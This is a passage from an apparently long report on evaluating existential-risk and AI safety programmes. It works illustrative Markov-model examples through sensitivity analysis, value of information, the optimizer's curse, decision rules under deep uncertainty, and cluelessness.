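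In a critique written for a training programme, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry point out that the effect begins to erode only after 1,000 years. Someone who doubts that present actions have lasting effects would not accept that the effect persists undiminished for that long. They also argue that Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty makes space settlement look more valuable than it should. Tarsney's lower bounds require settlement to be at least neutral on average in all but the most extravagant cases, and a future with widespread suffering could fail to meet that condition.

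Starting the erosion immediately would not change the survival comparison much by the standards of these models. If the effect eroded by 0.2% a year, about 14% of it would remain after 1,000 years, so the value would fall by a factor of seven. At 2% a year, only about two billionths would remain. Few people expect humanity to face a 2% yearly risk of extinction for a thousand years, but a law or social norm could easily have a 2% chance of reversal each year.

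### Improving the years that follow survival

A programme can also make later years better without making survival more likely, perhaps by improving the surviving civilisation's institutions or values. In Muñoz Morán's formula, such a programme would change the value path v but not the risk path r. Muñoz Morán mentions this possibility but leaves it for separate work.

In the running example, improving the quality of secure years could matter as much as improving the chance of survival. With a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, almost all the value comes from secure years. Civilisation can expect about 9,091 of them, which is the chance of becoming secure (91%) multiplied by the average length of the secure state (10,000 years). Multiplying this by the value of a secure year gives the total value, so a given percentage increase in any one of the three numbers raises the total by the same percentage.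 Programme A raises the chance of becoming secure by 0.09% of its current level, which is worth 8.3 years. A programme that made every secure year 0.09% better would be worth the same amount.

The value of secure years may also have more room to improve than the chance of reaching them. Raising that chance from 91% to 100% would add only about a tenth to the total value. If the average secure future achieved a fifth of its potential value, improving it might in principle multiply the total by five. Nobody has measured that fraction, and the value of the best possible future depends on contested moral views.

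Tarsney gives a reason to expect less from such programmes in practice. Later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if earlier ones fail, more easily than they can reverse an extinction. If the improvement has a 1% chance each year of being lost or becoming redundant, it lasts about 99 years on average instead of 10,000, and it would have to make secure years 9% better to match programme A. An evaluator who claims that a reform will last much longer should identify what would protect it, such as a constitution that is very hard to amend.

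Some futures might be so bad that survival is worse than extinction. Muñoz Morán's report gives each year a positive value in all twenty combinations and leaves negative paths to later research. Suppose a good secure year is worth 1 and a bad one −1. If a fifth of secure futures are bad, the average secure year is worth 0.6, so A's gain falls from 8.3 to 5.0 and B's from 11.6 to 6.7. Shifting one secure future in a hundred from bad to good would add about 180 years, far more than A or B would. If clearly more than half of secure futures were bad, A and B would both do harm by making secure futures more likely.

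## Running the sensitivity analysis

The base case uses the evaluator's preferred inputs. Programme A, which makes the perilous years safer, adds 8.3 expected years of civilisation, and programme B, which makes the peril more likely to end, adds 11.6. Each costs $1 billion. The inputs are illustrative, and a real evaluator's would be nearly as uncertain, so the next step is to find which inputs could change the choice between the programmes.

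Froolow, who models cost-effectiveness for a pharmaceutical company, argues that charity evaluators neglect methods that health economists learn in introductory courses. Froolow says the evaluators refine some inputs that hardly matter and leave important ones as they are, remarking that nothing better is available. Froolow counts a change as important if it would lead the funder to choose differently, even if it barely changes the totals.

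### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and leaves the rest at their base values. Halving and then doubling each input in turn gives these gains in expected years:

| Input | Base value | A, halved | B, halved | A, doubled | B, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in peril, d | 0.2% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| Becoming secure, s | 2% | 14.1 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Post-peril hazard, e | 0.01% | 16.6 | 23.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
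| A's cut in d | 1% | 4.2 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| B's rise in s | 1.5% | 8.3 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 22.9 |

B stays ahead when d, s or e changes, although each change affects both gains considerably. A moves ahead if its own effect doubles or if B's effect halves.

The result depends on the ranges, though. If e can be as high as 0.1%, varying e also reverses the ranking. Froolow warns that the analyst's choice of ranges partly determines what a sensitivity analysis finds. Froolow rebuilt the model that GiveWell used in 2022 to compare charities, which had at least 124 inputs, and varied each input by 5%, 20% or 50%, based on a rough judgement of how well it was known. At least ten of these single changes made HKI, a vitamin A charity, more cost-effective than Sightsavers, the leader in the base case. The most influential inputs were mainly value judgements, such as the discount rate, which no trial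 could settle.

A range around one preferred figure can also hide disagreement between sources. The health-economics network iDSI advises analysts to rerun the model with alternative sources for key inputs. For d, that means trying the different readings of the expert forecasts, since the choice between them is enough to reverse the ranking.

### Finding the threshold

Instead of trying values and seeing what happens, the evaluator can solve for the value at which the choice changes. In the three-state model, each programme's gain is a straight-line function of 1/e, the average number of years a secure civilisation lasts:

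gain from A = 0.041 + 0.000827/e

gain from B = −0.611 + 0.001223/e

A and B are equally good when the post-peril hazard, e, is about one in 1,650 a year (0.061%). B is better if the hazard is lower, and A is better if it is higher. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the hazard is one in 5,000 or one in 50,000 can still choose B, because both are below the threshold.

With the other inputs at their base values, A would also match B if it cut d by 1.4% instead of 1%, or if d were about 0.03%. But s would have to fall from 2% to about 0.024% a year for A to beat B, so better forecasts of when civilisation will become secure probably wouldn't change the choice between them.

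Froolow used the same method to check an error in GiveWell's model. GiveWell's estimate of the Against Malaria Foundation's value had left out the deaths that bed nets prevent indirectly. The foundation would have overtaken Sightsavers only if nets saved more than 1.44 lives indirectly for each life saved from malaria itself. GiveWell put the figure between 0.5 and 1 based on its reading of the research, so the error had probably not changed the ranking.

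### Changing inputs together

A threshold for one input moves when another input changes. The post-peril hazard at which A and B tie depends strongly on d:

| Loss in peril, d | Post-peril hazard at which A and B tie |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1 in 7,800 |
| 0.13% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,650 |
| 0.4% | 1 in 880 |

In every row, d is a little over three times the post-peril hazard. If a is A's percentage cut in d and b is B's percentage rise in s, then B is better, to a close approximation, when b is larger than a and

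d/e > (b + a × d/s) / (b − a)

With the base inputs, the right-hand side is 3.2, so the choice depends mainly on how much safer the secure state is than the perilous one, and much less on either hazard alone. If the two percentages are equal, A is better at every hazard. One-way tests would not have shown either result.

Most analysts look for such patterns by testing a grid of values, which soon becomes impractical. Ten values for each of five inputs require 100,000 runs. Chan and Maaz cite a review in which 86% of cost-effectiveness studies varied one input at a time, but only 45% varied several together. A grid can also be misleading because two of its points can meet a target while some of the points between them fail it, as in Chan and Maaz's example with healthy, sick and dead states.

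Chan and Maaz's method finds all the input values for which a conclusion holds. In a Markov model, the expected total is one polynomial in the inputs divided by another, and the denominator is always positive. Multiplying through by the denominators therefore turns a claim such as "B beats A" into a polynomial inequality. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition then divides the possible inputs into cells within which each polynomial keeps the same sign, so testing one point in a cell shows whether the claim holds throughout it. The number of cells usually grows too fast to handle more than a few inputs, but Chan and Maaz prove that these models have a structure that slows the growth, and they provide free software. The method also covers undiscounted models with an absorbing state, the type used for A and B.

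They apply it to a plan to deliver defibrillators by drone in Ontario. The original study had tested drone costs of two and five times the estimate. The exact region is

m ≤ 154.46p − 132.46pq

where m is the cost multiple, p is the chance that a bystander uses the defibrillator, and q is the first-year death rate among the healthiest survivors. At the study's default values, the drones remain cost-effective until they cost about 70 times the estimate.

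An exact region shows the conditions under which a conclusion holds, but not how likely those conditions are. It is useful to an evaluator who can't justify a probability distribution, but a funder who wants an expected value still has to assign probabilities.

### Drawing inputs from distributions

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis, which draws the inputs at random thousands of times, gives a range of results and an average for each programme.

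That average can differ greatly from the result of a single run at average inputs. Suppose the post-peril hazard is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.001. A civilisation that becomes secure can expect 10,000 more years in the first case and 1,000 in the second, an average of 5,500. The average hazard is 0.00055, which gives only about 1,800 years. A single run at the average hazard also hides most of the difference between the programmes. In that run, A gains 1.5 years and B gains 1.6, but the correct averages are 4.6 and 6.1.

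*Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using BCEA*, a textbook chapter on software for health economists, explains that when a model is non-linear, the average of its results is not the result at the average inputs. Health economists therefore need the simulation to get the central estimate right, as well as to see how uncertain it is.

#### Choosing the distributions

*Parameterizing Distributions for PSA*, a software guide, recommends a beta distribution for probabilities, because it stays between 0 and 1, and a gamma distribution for costs, because it excludes negative values. Impossible values can distort the results. In some runs of Froolow's simulation of GiveWell's model, deworming appeared to harm people, mostly because the program had drawn an impossible value for an input that converts income into welfare.

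For the post-peril hazard, excluding impossible values is easier than deciding how much weight to give hazards near zero, and the average result depends mostly on that weight. The log-uniform distributions below give each tenfold range equal probability.

| Distribution of e | Average secure years | Gain, A | Gain, B | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on 0.01% and 0.1% | 5,500 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 50% |
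| Uniform from 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,560 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
| Log-uniform from 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,910 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 78% |
| Log-uniform from 0.0001% to 0.1% | 145,000 | 120 | 176 | 93% |

Extending the lower limit from one in 10,000 to one in a million multiplies both gains by about 40. The choice between A and B is the same in every row, but a comparison with bed nets could depend entirely on that limit, so the evaluator should report how the results change with it.

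#### Choosing the correlations

Many simulations draw each input independently, although the same cause may affect several of them. Suppose A's cut in d is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, and the post-peril hazard is again equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.1%. If the two are independent, A gains 5.7 years on average and B gains 6.1. If A achieves the 2% cut only when the hazard is lower, perhaps because competent regulators bring about both, its average rises to 8.5. If it achieves the 2% cut only when the hazard is higher, its average falls to 2.9. B's average is 6.1 in all three cases, so the correlation alone can change which programme looks better.

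Froolow notes that health economists have a standard method for producing correlated draws, the Cholesky decomposition, which combines independent random numbers in proportions that give the required correlations. A commenter on Froolow's essay suggested modelling the shared cause directly, which is easier to interpret. In this example, the evaluator would first draw whether regulators are competent and then draw the other inputs given that result. Drug evaluators can often estimate correlations from patient data, but AI safety evaluators usually have to rely on judgement, so it is best to run the model with at least one positive and one negative correlation between the most important inputs.

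### Reading an acceptability curve

A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the share of simulations in which each option has the highest net benefit against the price the funder is willing to pay. Here the price is measured in dollars per expected year of civilisation, and the options are funding A, funding B and funding neither.

With even odds on the two hazards and the programmes' base effects, the curves have only a few steps. Funding neither is always best below $86 million a year. Above that price, B is best in the lower-hazard half of the cases. In the other half, funding neither remains best up to $1.15 billion, above which A is best. B's curve never rises above 50%, but its average cost is $164 million per expected year, so a funder willing to pay $500 million should fund B.

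The curve shows how likely each programme is to be the better one, but people often misread it as a ranking. If the higher hazard had a 90% probability, A would be the better programme nine times out of ten, yet B would gain slightly more on average (1.7 years against 1.6), because B's advantage at the lower hazard (3.3 years) is much larger than A's at the higher one (about a quarter of a year). A has the larger expected gain only if the higher hazard is at least 93% likely.

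The share of runs in which each option came first was also misleading in Froolow's 500 simulations of the charities. Sightsavers and HKI each came first in about a third of the runs. Malaria Consortium performed well but rarely came first, because whenever malaria was worse than expected, the Against Malaria Foundation did slightly better still. An option can therefore have a low share of first places just because a similar option does slightly better in the same conditions. Froolow stresses that the distributions were rough guesses and that GiveWell would need to choose its own before acting on these results.

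### The value of information

A funder may be able to pay for research before choosing an option. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth first, and no study can be worth more than this. To calculate it, the evaluator averages the value of the best option in each simulation, then subtracts the average value of the option that is best overall.

If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.1%, the funder would choose B without further research. Only learning that it was 0.1% would change that choice, leading the funder to switch to A and gain 0.26 years. This would happen half the time, so the information is worth only about 0.13 expected years, or $21 million at B's average price. The hazard greatly affects how much either programme achieves, but B is nearly always the better choice or close to it.

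Now suppose A's effect is uncertain too, with the same even odds on 0.5% and 2% and no correlation with the hazard. Learning that effect would be worth 1.5 expected years, or about $250 million, compared with 0.24 years for learning the hazard alone. Once the funder knows A's effect, learning the hazard too adds nothing, because A is the better option at both hazard levels if its effect is 2% and at neither if it is 0.5%. A funder with these beliefs should pay to find out whether the testing methods work before commissioning forecasts of the distant future.

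*Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and colleagues) recommends reporting the value of information alongside acceptability curves. The BCEA chapter shows why with an invented example of a vaccination programme. At £25,000 per QALY, vaccination has a 53% chance of being better than no vaccination. Perfect information is worth only £2.41 per person, but more than £160 million across the UK population of 67 million, which could pay for a large trial. In a second example, on helping people quit smoking, the option that looks best has only about a 60% chance of being the best, but more research may not be worthwhile because the options differ little and fewer people would use them.

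Froolow did a similar calculation for HKI. GiveWell had marked down the charity's benefits by about a third to allow for problems such as false records and double treatment. If the true reduction were less than 8%, HKI would be a better choice than Sightsavers. Under Froolow's simplified distribution, the chance of this was 12%. Learning the true reduction would be worth about $4 million, assuming GiveWell then moved all its money to the better charity.

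Such figures are upper limits, because real studies leave some uncertainty. The limit is especially loose for AI safety, where a study might measure how widely an intervention is adopted but not how adoption affects the chance of catastrophe.

### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

The most ambitious public attempt to apply these methods is Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023. It compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects by the years of healthy life they save per $1,000. Users set a distribution for each input, and the program draws 150,000 independent samples.

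The model assumes that a project changes existential risk for only a few decades. Each draw determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, whether a catastrophe would have occurred, and how long humanity survives. The default horizon is 1,000 years, with the population limited by what Earth can support. If the user extends the horizon, humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed, and the population grows with the volume of space it has reached.

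By default, a large AI safety project has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it reduces the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it. Overall, the project has about a 1.9% chance of success and a 0.8% chance of backfiring. A backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good, so including it lowers the expected benefit by only about 13%. A reader questioned such a low chance of success for more than $8 billion. Rethink Priorities replied that the technical problem might be too hard for money to solve, or so easy that others would solve it anyway, and that developers might not adopt a solution.

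When users allow for a long future, the average benefit of these projects swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 draws to the next, and it settles only after billions of draws. Very few draws contain a catastrophe that the project prevents or causes, and how much each catastrophe matters depends on how long humanity would have lasted and how fast it would have spread. A single catastrophe caused by the project in a draw with rapid space settlement can outweigh every success in the sample.

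A milder version of this problem affects the running example. Suppose an evaluator simulates 150,000 histories without programme A and another 150,000 with it. The lengths of the histories vary so much that the difference between the two average lengths has a standard error of about 36 years, more than four times A's true gain of 8.3 years. Reducing the standard error to one year would take about 200 million histories of each kind. The formula for the three-state model gives the exact answer immediately.

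Rethink Priorities' developers told readers that they used random draws because simulation works for almost any model, whereas a formula may stop working when the model changes. Michael Dickens, who helped build the model, later wrote code for exact and numerical calculation in his spare time, but adapting the whole program to use it would have taken too long. Such methods would remove sampling noise, but the average would still depend on a few extreme possibilities because that dependence comes from the inputs.

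Rethink Priorities found that the expected value of reducing existential risk depends largely on the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space. If the user allows for rapid expansion, the expected value becomes extremely high, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion is. Even for less speculative projects, results too rare to appear on the charts could account for a large share of the average.

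Its developers list several limits:

- The existential risk part covers only projects that lower the near-term risk of extinction, and omits work such as improving how institutions make decisions.
- Choosing a distribution for something nobody understands can give a false sense of having dealt with the uncertainty.
- The model includes no uncertainty about its own structure, so its range of results is probably too narrow.
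- It draws inputs independently, although some are probably related. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative.

The default values are another weakness. Rethink Priorities had hoped to base them on the best evidence, but its team could not agree on the figures. It advises users to put "very little trust" in the project defaults. One reader replied that many people would use them anyway, which seems likely in a tool with so many settings.

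Readers also disagreed about whether the model favours existential risk work. One thought it undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because it ignored most of what advanced technology might make possible. Another pointed out that extending the time horizon raises the value of existential risk projects but not of health projects, whose long-term effects the model omits. The second objection matters more when comparing causes, because no choice of inputs can correct it. The model is more useful for finding which inputs affect the results most than for ranking causes.

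### Comparing whole structures

To test the model's structure, the evaluator has to build other versions and run both programmes through each. These four versions use the base inputs:

| Structure | Gain, A | Gain, B |
|---|---|---|
| Three states, with both effects lasting throughout the peril | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| The same, plus a collapse from which civilisation can recover | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Three states, with B's effect ending after 20 years | 8.3 | 4.2 |
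| Peril that ends after exactly 50 years, whatever anyone does | 9.1 | 0 |

Adding a collapse state barely changes the result here, but the structure in the last row reverses the choice. B works by ending the peril sooner, so it achieves nothing if the peril ends on a fixed date, as in Thorstad's model. An evaluator who considers only the first and last structures possible should choose B only if the first is at least 73% likely. Varying e within the first structure would not reveal this threshold.

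The BCEA chapter describes two ways to combine structures. In principle, the analyst gives each possible structure a prior probability and updates it on the data, but this requires a complete list of structures, which analysts rarely have. In practice, the analyst can compare a few models and give more weight to those that fit the data well without being too complex. Recent data can't distinguish a peril that ends on a fixed date from one that ends when safety work succeeds, so neither method helps much with AI catastrophe, and the weights have to come from argument. As Sepulveda-Jimenez found for long-run collapse, the gap between structures can exceed the uncertainty within any of them, so a funder should see the separate results before any average.

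### The optimizer's curse

Even if each programme's estimate is unbiased, the highest one in a list is likely to be too high. That programme probably came first partly because it is good and partly because the errors happened to favour it. Smith and Winkler named this effect and proposed a correction in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose three programmes are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With thirty programmes, it would average about 2. This overestimate shrinks when the programmes really differ, because whether the best one comes first then depends less on luck, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In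 that case, the funder picks the best programme 73% of the time.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse doesn't mean the decision is bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the highest one is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than estimated. If some are much less reliable than others, the ranking can also be wrong, because the estimate for a speculative programme is more likely to contain a large error in its favour.

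The correction moves each estimate towards what the evaluator would have expected before studying the programme:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

Suppose that programmes costing $1 billion typically gain 5 expected years, with a standard deviation of 3 between programmes. The estimate for A is 8.3 years with an error of 3, and the estimate for B is 11.6 years with an error of 9, because it is harder to judge what would end the peril. A's estimate therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and B's gets 0.1. The corrected estimates are 6.7 years for A and 5.7 for B, so A now ranks first. B would keep its lead if its error were below about 5.2 years.

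The formula is easy to apply, but its inputs are hard to defend. A charity evaluator can measure the errors in some earlier estimates by comparing them with later trials, but nobody has observed the true effect of any programme on existential risk. The formula also assumes normal distributions and independent errors. If the estimates for A and B are both too high because they use the same post-peril hazard, the shared error favours neither programme, and treating it as independent would correct too much. Applying the full correction to an estimate that has already been reduced for weak evidence would penalise the programme twice for the same doubt.

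## Deciding when no probability distribution can be defended

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis needs a distribution for every uncertain input, but for some inputs nobody can defend one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes methods developed at RAND, a policy research organisation, for this kind of deep uncertainty.

To find out whether uncertainty is deep, the evaluator should locate the point at which the choice between programmes changes, then ask whether any evidence rules out the distributions on one side or the other. A wide range is not enough, since the yearly chance of becoming secure could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the choice between programmes A and B. Suppose instead that the post-peril hazard is either 0.01% or 0.1% a year. B has the larger expected gain if the lower hazard has a probability above about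 7%. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about a secure future might put that probability at 2%, while someone who expects safe AI to suppress other dangers might put it at 50%. We have no data from a secure civilisation that could rule out either estimate.

Another sign that no probability distribution can be defended is that people still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Different definitions explain only part of this disagreement.

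### Three rules applied to two programmes

Several decision rules need no probabilities, or only rough ones. This table applies them to the illustrative gains from A and B, measured in expected years of civilisation. Regret is how far an option's gain falls short of the best gain available at the same hazard.

| Option | Gain at 0.01% hazard | Gain at 0.1% hazard | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
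|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 8.3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3.3 |
| Programme B | 11.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |

Under maximin, the funder chooses the option with the best worst case, which is A. The rule requires only a list of possible cases, and it suits someone who must guarantee a minimum result. The usual objection is that no other case affects the choice. A's advantage in the worst case is about three months, and the funder would still choose A if B gained a million years at the lower hazard. The rule also works here only because each case is an average over many possible histories. Among single histories, the worst would be a catastrophe next year whichever programme received the money, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either one.

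Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is B. Wrongly choosing B loses at most 0.26 years, while wrongly choosing A loses up to 3.3. This rule accounts for the size of a mistake, but its result depends heavily on the most optimistic case on the list. If the evaluator adds a hazard of one in a million a year, A's largest regret rises to almost 400 years. B's regret stays below 0.65 years at any hazard.

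A more technical objection is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a third programme protects against a danger that exists only if the hazard is high, so it gains 5 years at the higher hazard and nothing at the lower. Its largest regret is 11.6 years, which rules it out. But adding it raises A's largest regret to 4.1 years and B's to 4.4, so the funder should now choose A instead of B. It is hard to see why a programme the funder rejects should reverse the choice between the other two.

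Expected value avoids both problems, but it requires a probability. Here the evaluator needs only to judge whether the lower hazard is more than 7% likely, which is easier than naming an exact figure. An evaluator with no evidence might assign equal odds, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness*. Someone about to see a book of unknown colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Similarly, the lowest hazard gets a probability of 50% if the evaluator considers two hazards and 10% if they consider ten.

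Evaluators can also combine the rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages welfare over the uncertain numbers within each climate model, then looks for the emissions policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. The study justifies minimising maximum regret by the rule's long use in decision theory and environmental research, but long use doesn't show that the rule is right. An alternative version minimises the average regret. With equal weights, this is equivalent to maximising the average gain, so it reintroduces equal probabilities for the models.

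The combined approach gives a different answer for A and B. The sensitivity analysis covered both programmes under four model structures, with the post-peril hazard at 0.01%. A's largest regret is 4.7 years, in the structure with a recoverable collapse, while B's is 9.1 years, in the structure where the peril ends on a fixed date. A funder using minimax regret should therefore choose B if only the hazard is in doubt, but A if the structure is in doubt. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which cases are plausible enough to list, and that judgement can determine the answer just as a probability would.

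### Robust decision making

Instead of ranking fixed options, an analyst can try to improve them. Lempert and colleagues call their version robust decision making and describe it as running the usual analysis backward. The analyst starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails:

1. The people involved agree on goals, options and uncertainties.
2. The analyst runs the model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions.
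3. Statistical methods identify the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail.
4. The participants revise the plan, compare the trade-offs and test it again.

The aim is a plan that performs acceptably in many futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. Such plans often include instructions to watch for particular developments and change course if they occur.

RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on a 75% increase in groundwater use and a 600% increase in recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan's cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

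The failures occurred only when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. RAND then tested an adaptive version in which the agency took the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose the adaptive version and added more recycling and more storage of surplus water. The resulting plan failed in 25 cases. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

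These counts are not probabilities. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases has a 12.5% chance of failure only if all the cases are equally likely, which is the sort of assumption the method is meant to avoid. The counts also depend on where the agency set the limit for failure. They are more useful for showing what makes a plan fail and whether a revision helps.

A second RAND study reached a conclusion that held for most values of a disputed assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. Two official agencies expected the programme to cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of model runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress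 would cover. The programme saved money under almost any assumption about that share except zero. RAND could therefore show, without predicting what Congress would do, that the official result depended on an unlikely case.

An adaptive plan could reduce the largest possible regret in choosing between A and B. As an illustration, suppose A cuts the perilous hazard by either 0.5% or 2%, and nobody can defend odds on which. A funder who commits to A could regret it by about 7 years, and one who commits to B by about 5. If the funder instead spends a tenth of the money on a pilot of A, learns the true effect and gives the rest to the better programme, the largest regret falls below one year, assuming benefits are proportional to spending.

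Finding something to monitor is difficult. The water agency could measure its supply every five years, but a real pilot of A could measure little beyond adoption, and nothing observable now would reveal the hazard in a secure state centuries away. Adaptive planning therefore helps most with the early steps in a programme's chain of effects.

### Robust planning in AI policy

Researchers have recently urged AI policymakers to adopt these methods, though they have mostly argued for them without running models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and say too little about what others should do when prevention fails. People who cannot agree on the probability of a disaster can still disclose how they would respond to one. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers,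 cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

*tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a proposal for a software project or consultancy, would go further and test AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author had not seen anyone do this in AI governance. The proposal acknowledges that governments and companies may hide the developments a plan is supposed to watch for, so a warning could come too late. It also acknowledges that if several policy organisations use the same model, they may all overlook the same danger.

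Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Whatever the date, they recommend technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, better tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if advanced AI is close. This sorting is a matter of judgement, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the policies they recommend for any date might not mature in time if AI arrives within a few years.

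They suggest setting triggers for a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against automatic responses, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing dramatic policy changes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly calls for regulators who can act early, scale up their response and adjust as conditions change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible.

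This work supports giving grants in stages and asking applicants what evidence would make them change course. It does not yet provide a tested estimate of how much more robust these practices make any AI safety programme.

### Sets of probabilities

An evaluator who cannot defend one probability may still be able to defend a range. Philosophers represent such a range with a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) defends a cautious rule for choosing with such a set, called the maximality rule. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. An option is permissible if no alternative beats it under all of them.

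Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of the lower hazard somewhere between 10% and 60%. B has the larger expected gain throughout that range, so the funder should choose it. If the range is instead 1% to 60%, A has the larger expected gain at 1% and B at 60%, so the rule does not rank them against each other. It still ranks both above funding neither.

Being unranked differs from being equally good. If A and B were equally good, adding a small benefit to A would make A better than B. With the wider range, A could gain 0.05 years at each hazard and the two would still be unranked, because B would remain well ahead at the 60% end.

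Mogensen acknowledges that maximality can permit odd choices when there are three or more options. Suppose the funder could split the money equally between A and B, at a small administrative cost. The split would not have the highest expected value at any probability in the wider range. But neither programme alone beats it at every probability, so maximality permits it. The rival liberal rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set, so it would rule out the split.

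### Cluelessness

Greaves distinguishes two ways people can be ignorant of the consequences of their actions. Helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and everything those children do. These effects do not fade, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. In a random walk, for example, where each step is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

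Someone deciding whether to help can ignore such effects. They have no more reason to think that helping will produce the better children than that refusing will, so the unknown effects don't change the difference in expected value between the two choices. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness" and considers it harmless.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Mogensen applies it to bed nets. Saving children from malaria may make the future population larger or smaller, and people disagree about which would be better. Private charities may also affect how governments run public health. If these indirect effects matter more than the lives saved directly, some reasonable probabilities may imply that bed nets are worse than almost any other use of the money. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need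 not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on each treat for a seriously ill child.

This conclusion is uncomfortable for evaluators of every cause. AI safety programmes have obvious indirect effects that could be good or bad, such as speeding up AI development. But a funder who switches to bed nets for that reason avoids the problem only by choosing to ignore the long-term effects of bed nets.

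*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) agrees that just assigning numbers is too glib, but rejects sets of probabilities as the remedy. It proposes that people keep precise probabilities but treat them as fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily move them. It also points out that the feeling of a deeper problem would remain even if everyone knew that probabilities should be precise.

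For A and B, fragility gives more guidance than maximality. An evaluator whose best guess for the lower hazard is 20%, but who could imagine changing it to 2% after a week's thought, can still choose B and ask whether the week would be worthwhile. A defender of sets of probabilities would answer that the 20% was arbitrary to begin with, so acting on it makes the decision arbitrary too. That objection is fair when the options have similar merits across the whole range, but it is less convincing here because choosing B by mistake would lose so little.

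Unawareness is a further difficulty, because the long-term future will probably depend on events that nobody has thought of, and an evaluator cannot assign probabilities to them. The evaluator can still calculate how large a missing consideration would have to be to reverse the choice between A and B. At even odds on the two hazards, B leads A by about 1.5 expected years, so a missing consideration with a 10% chance of being real would have to favour A by about 15 years. Some of the considerations already examined are larger than that. For example, an additional competitor in the race to build advanced AI changed the expected future by about 95 years. The evaluator therefore cannot assume that any missing considerations are too small to matter.

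### Duffy's twelve scenarios

One way to reduce these problems is to leave the distant future out of the calculation. In a 2023 evaluation for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy considers whether existential risk work would still be a good use of money if only the next few generations counted. She uses a horizon of 120 to 180 years, long enough to cover the lives of her possible grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren, and assumes that population and quality of life stay close to present levels.

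Duffy imagines twelve projects that cost $100 million each. They differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely an effect is to be good, how much good a success does and how much harm a backfire does. The harm from a backfire is always smaller on average than the benefit of a success. The results in healthy years are averages that don't account for risk aversion. The last column uses two formal models to add a slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm.

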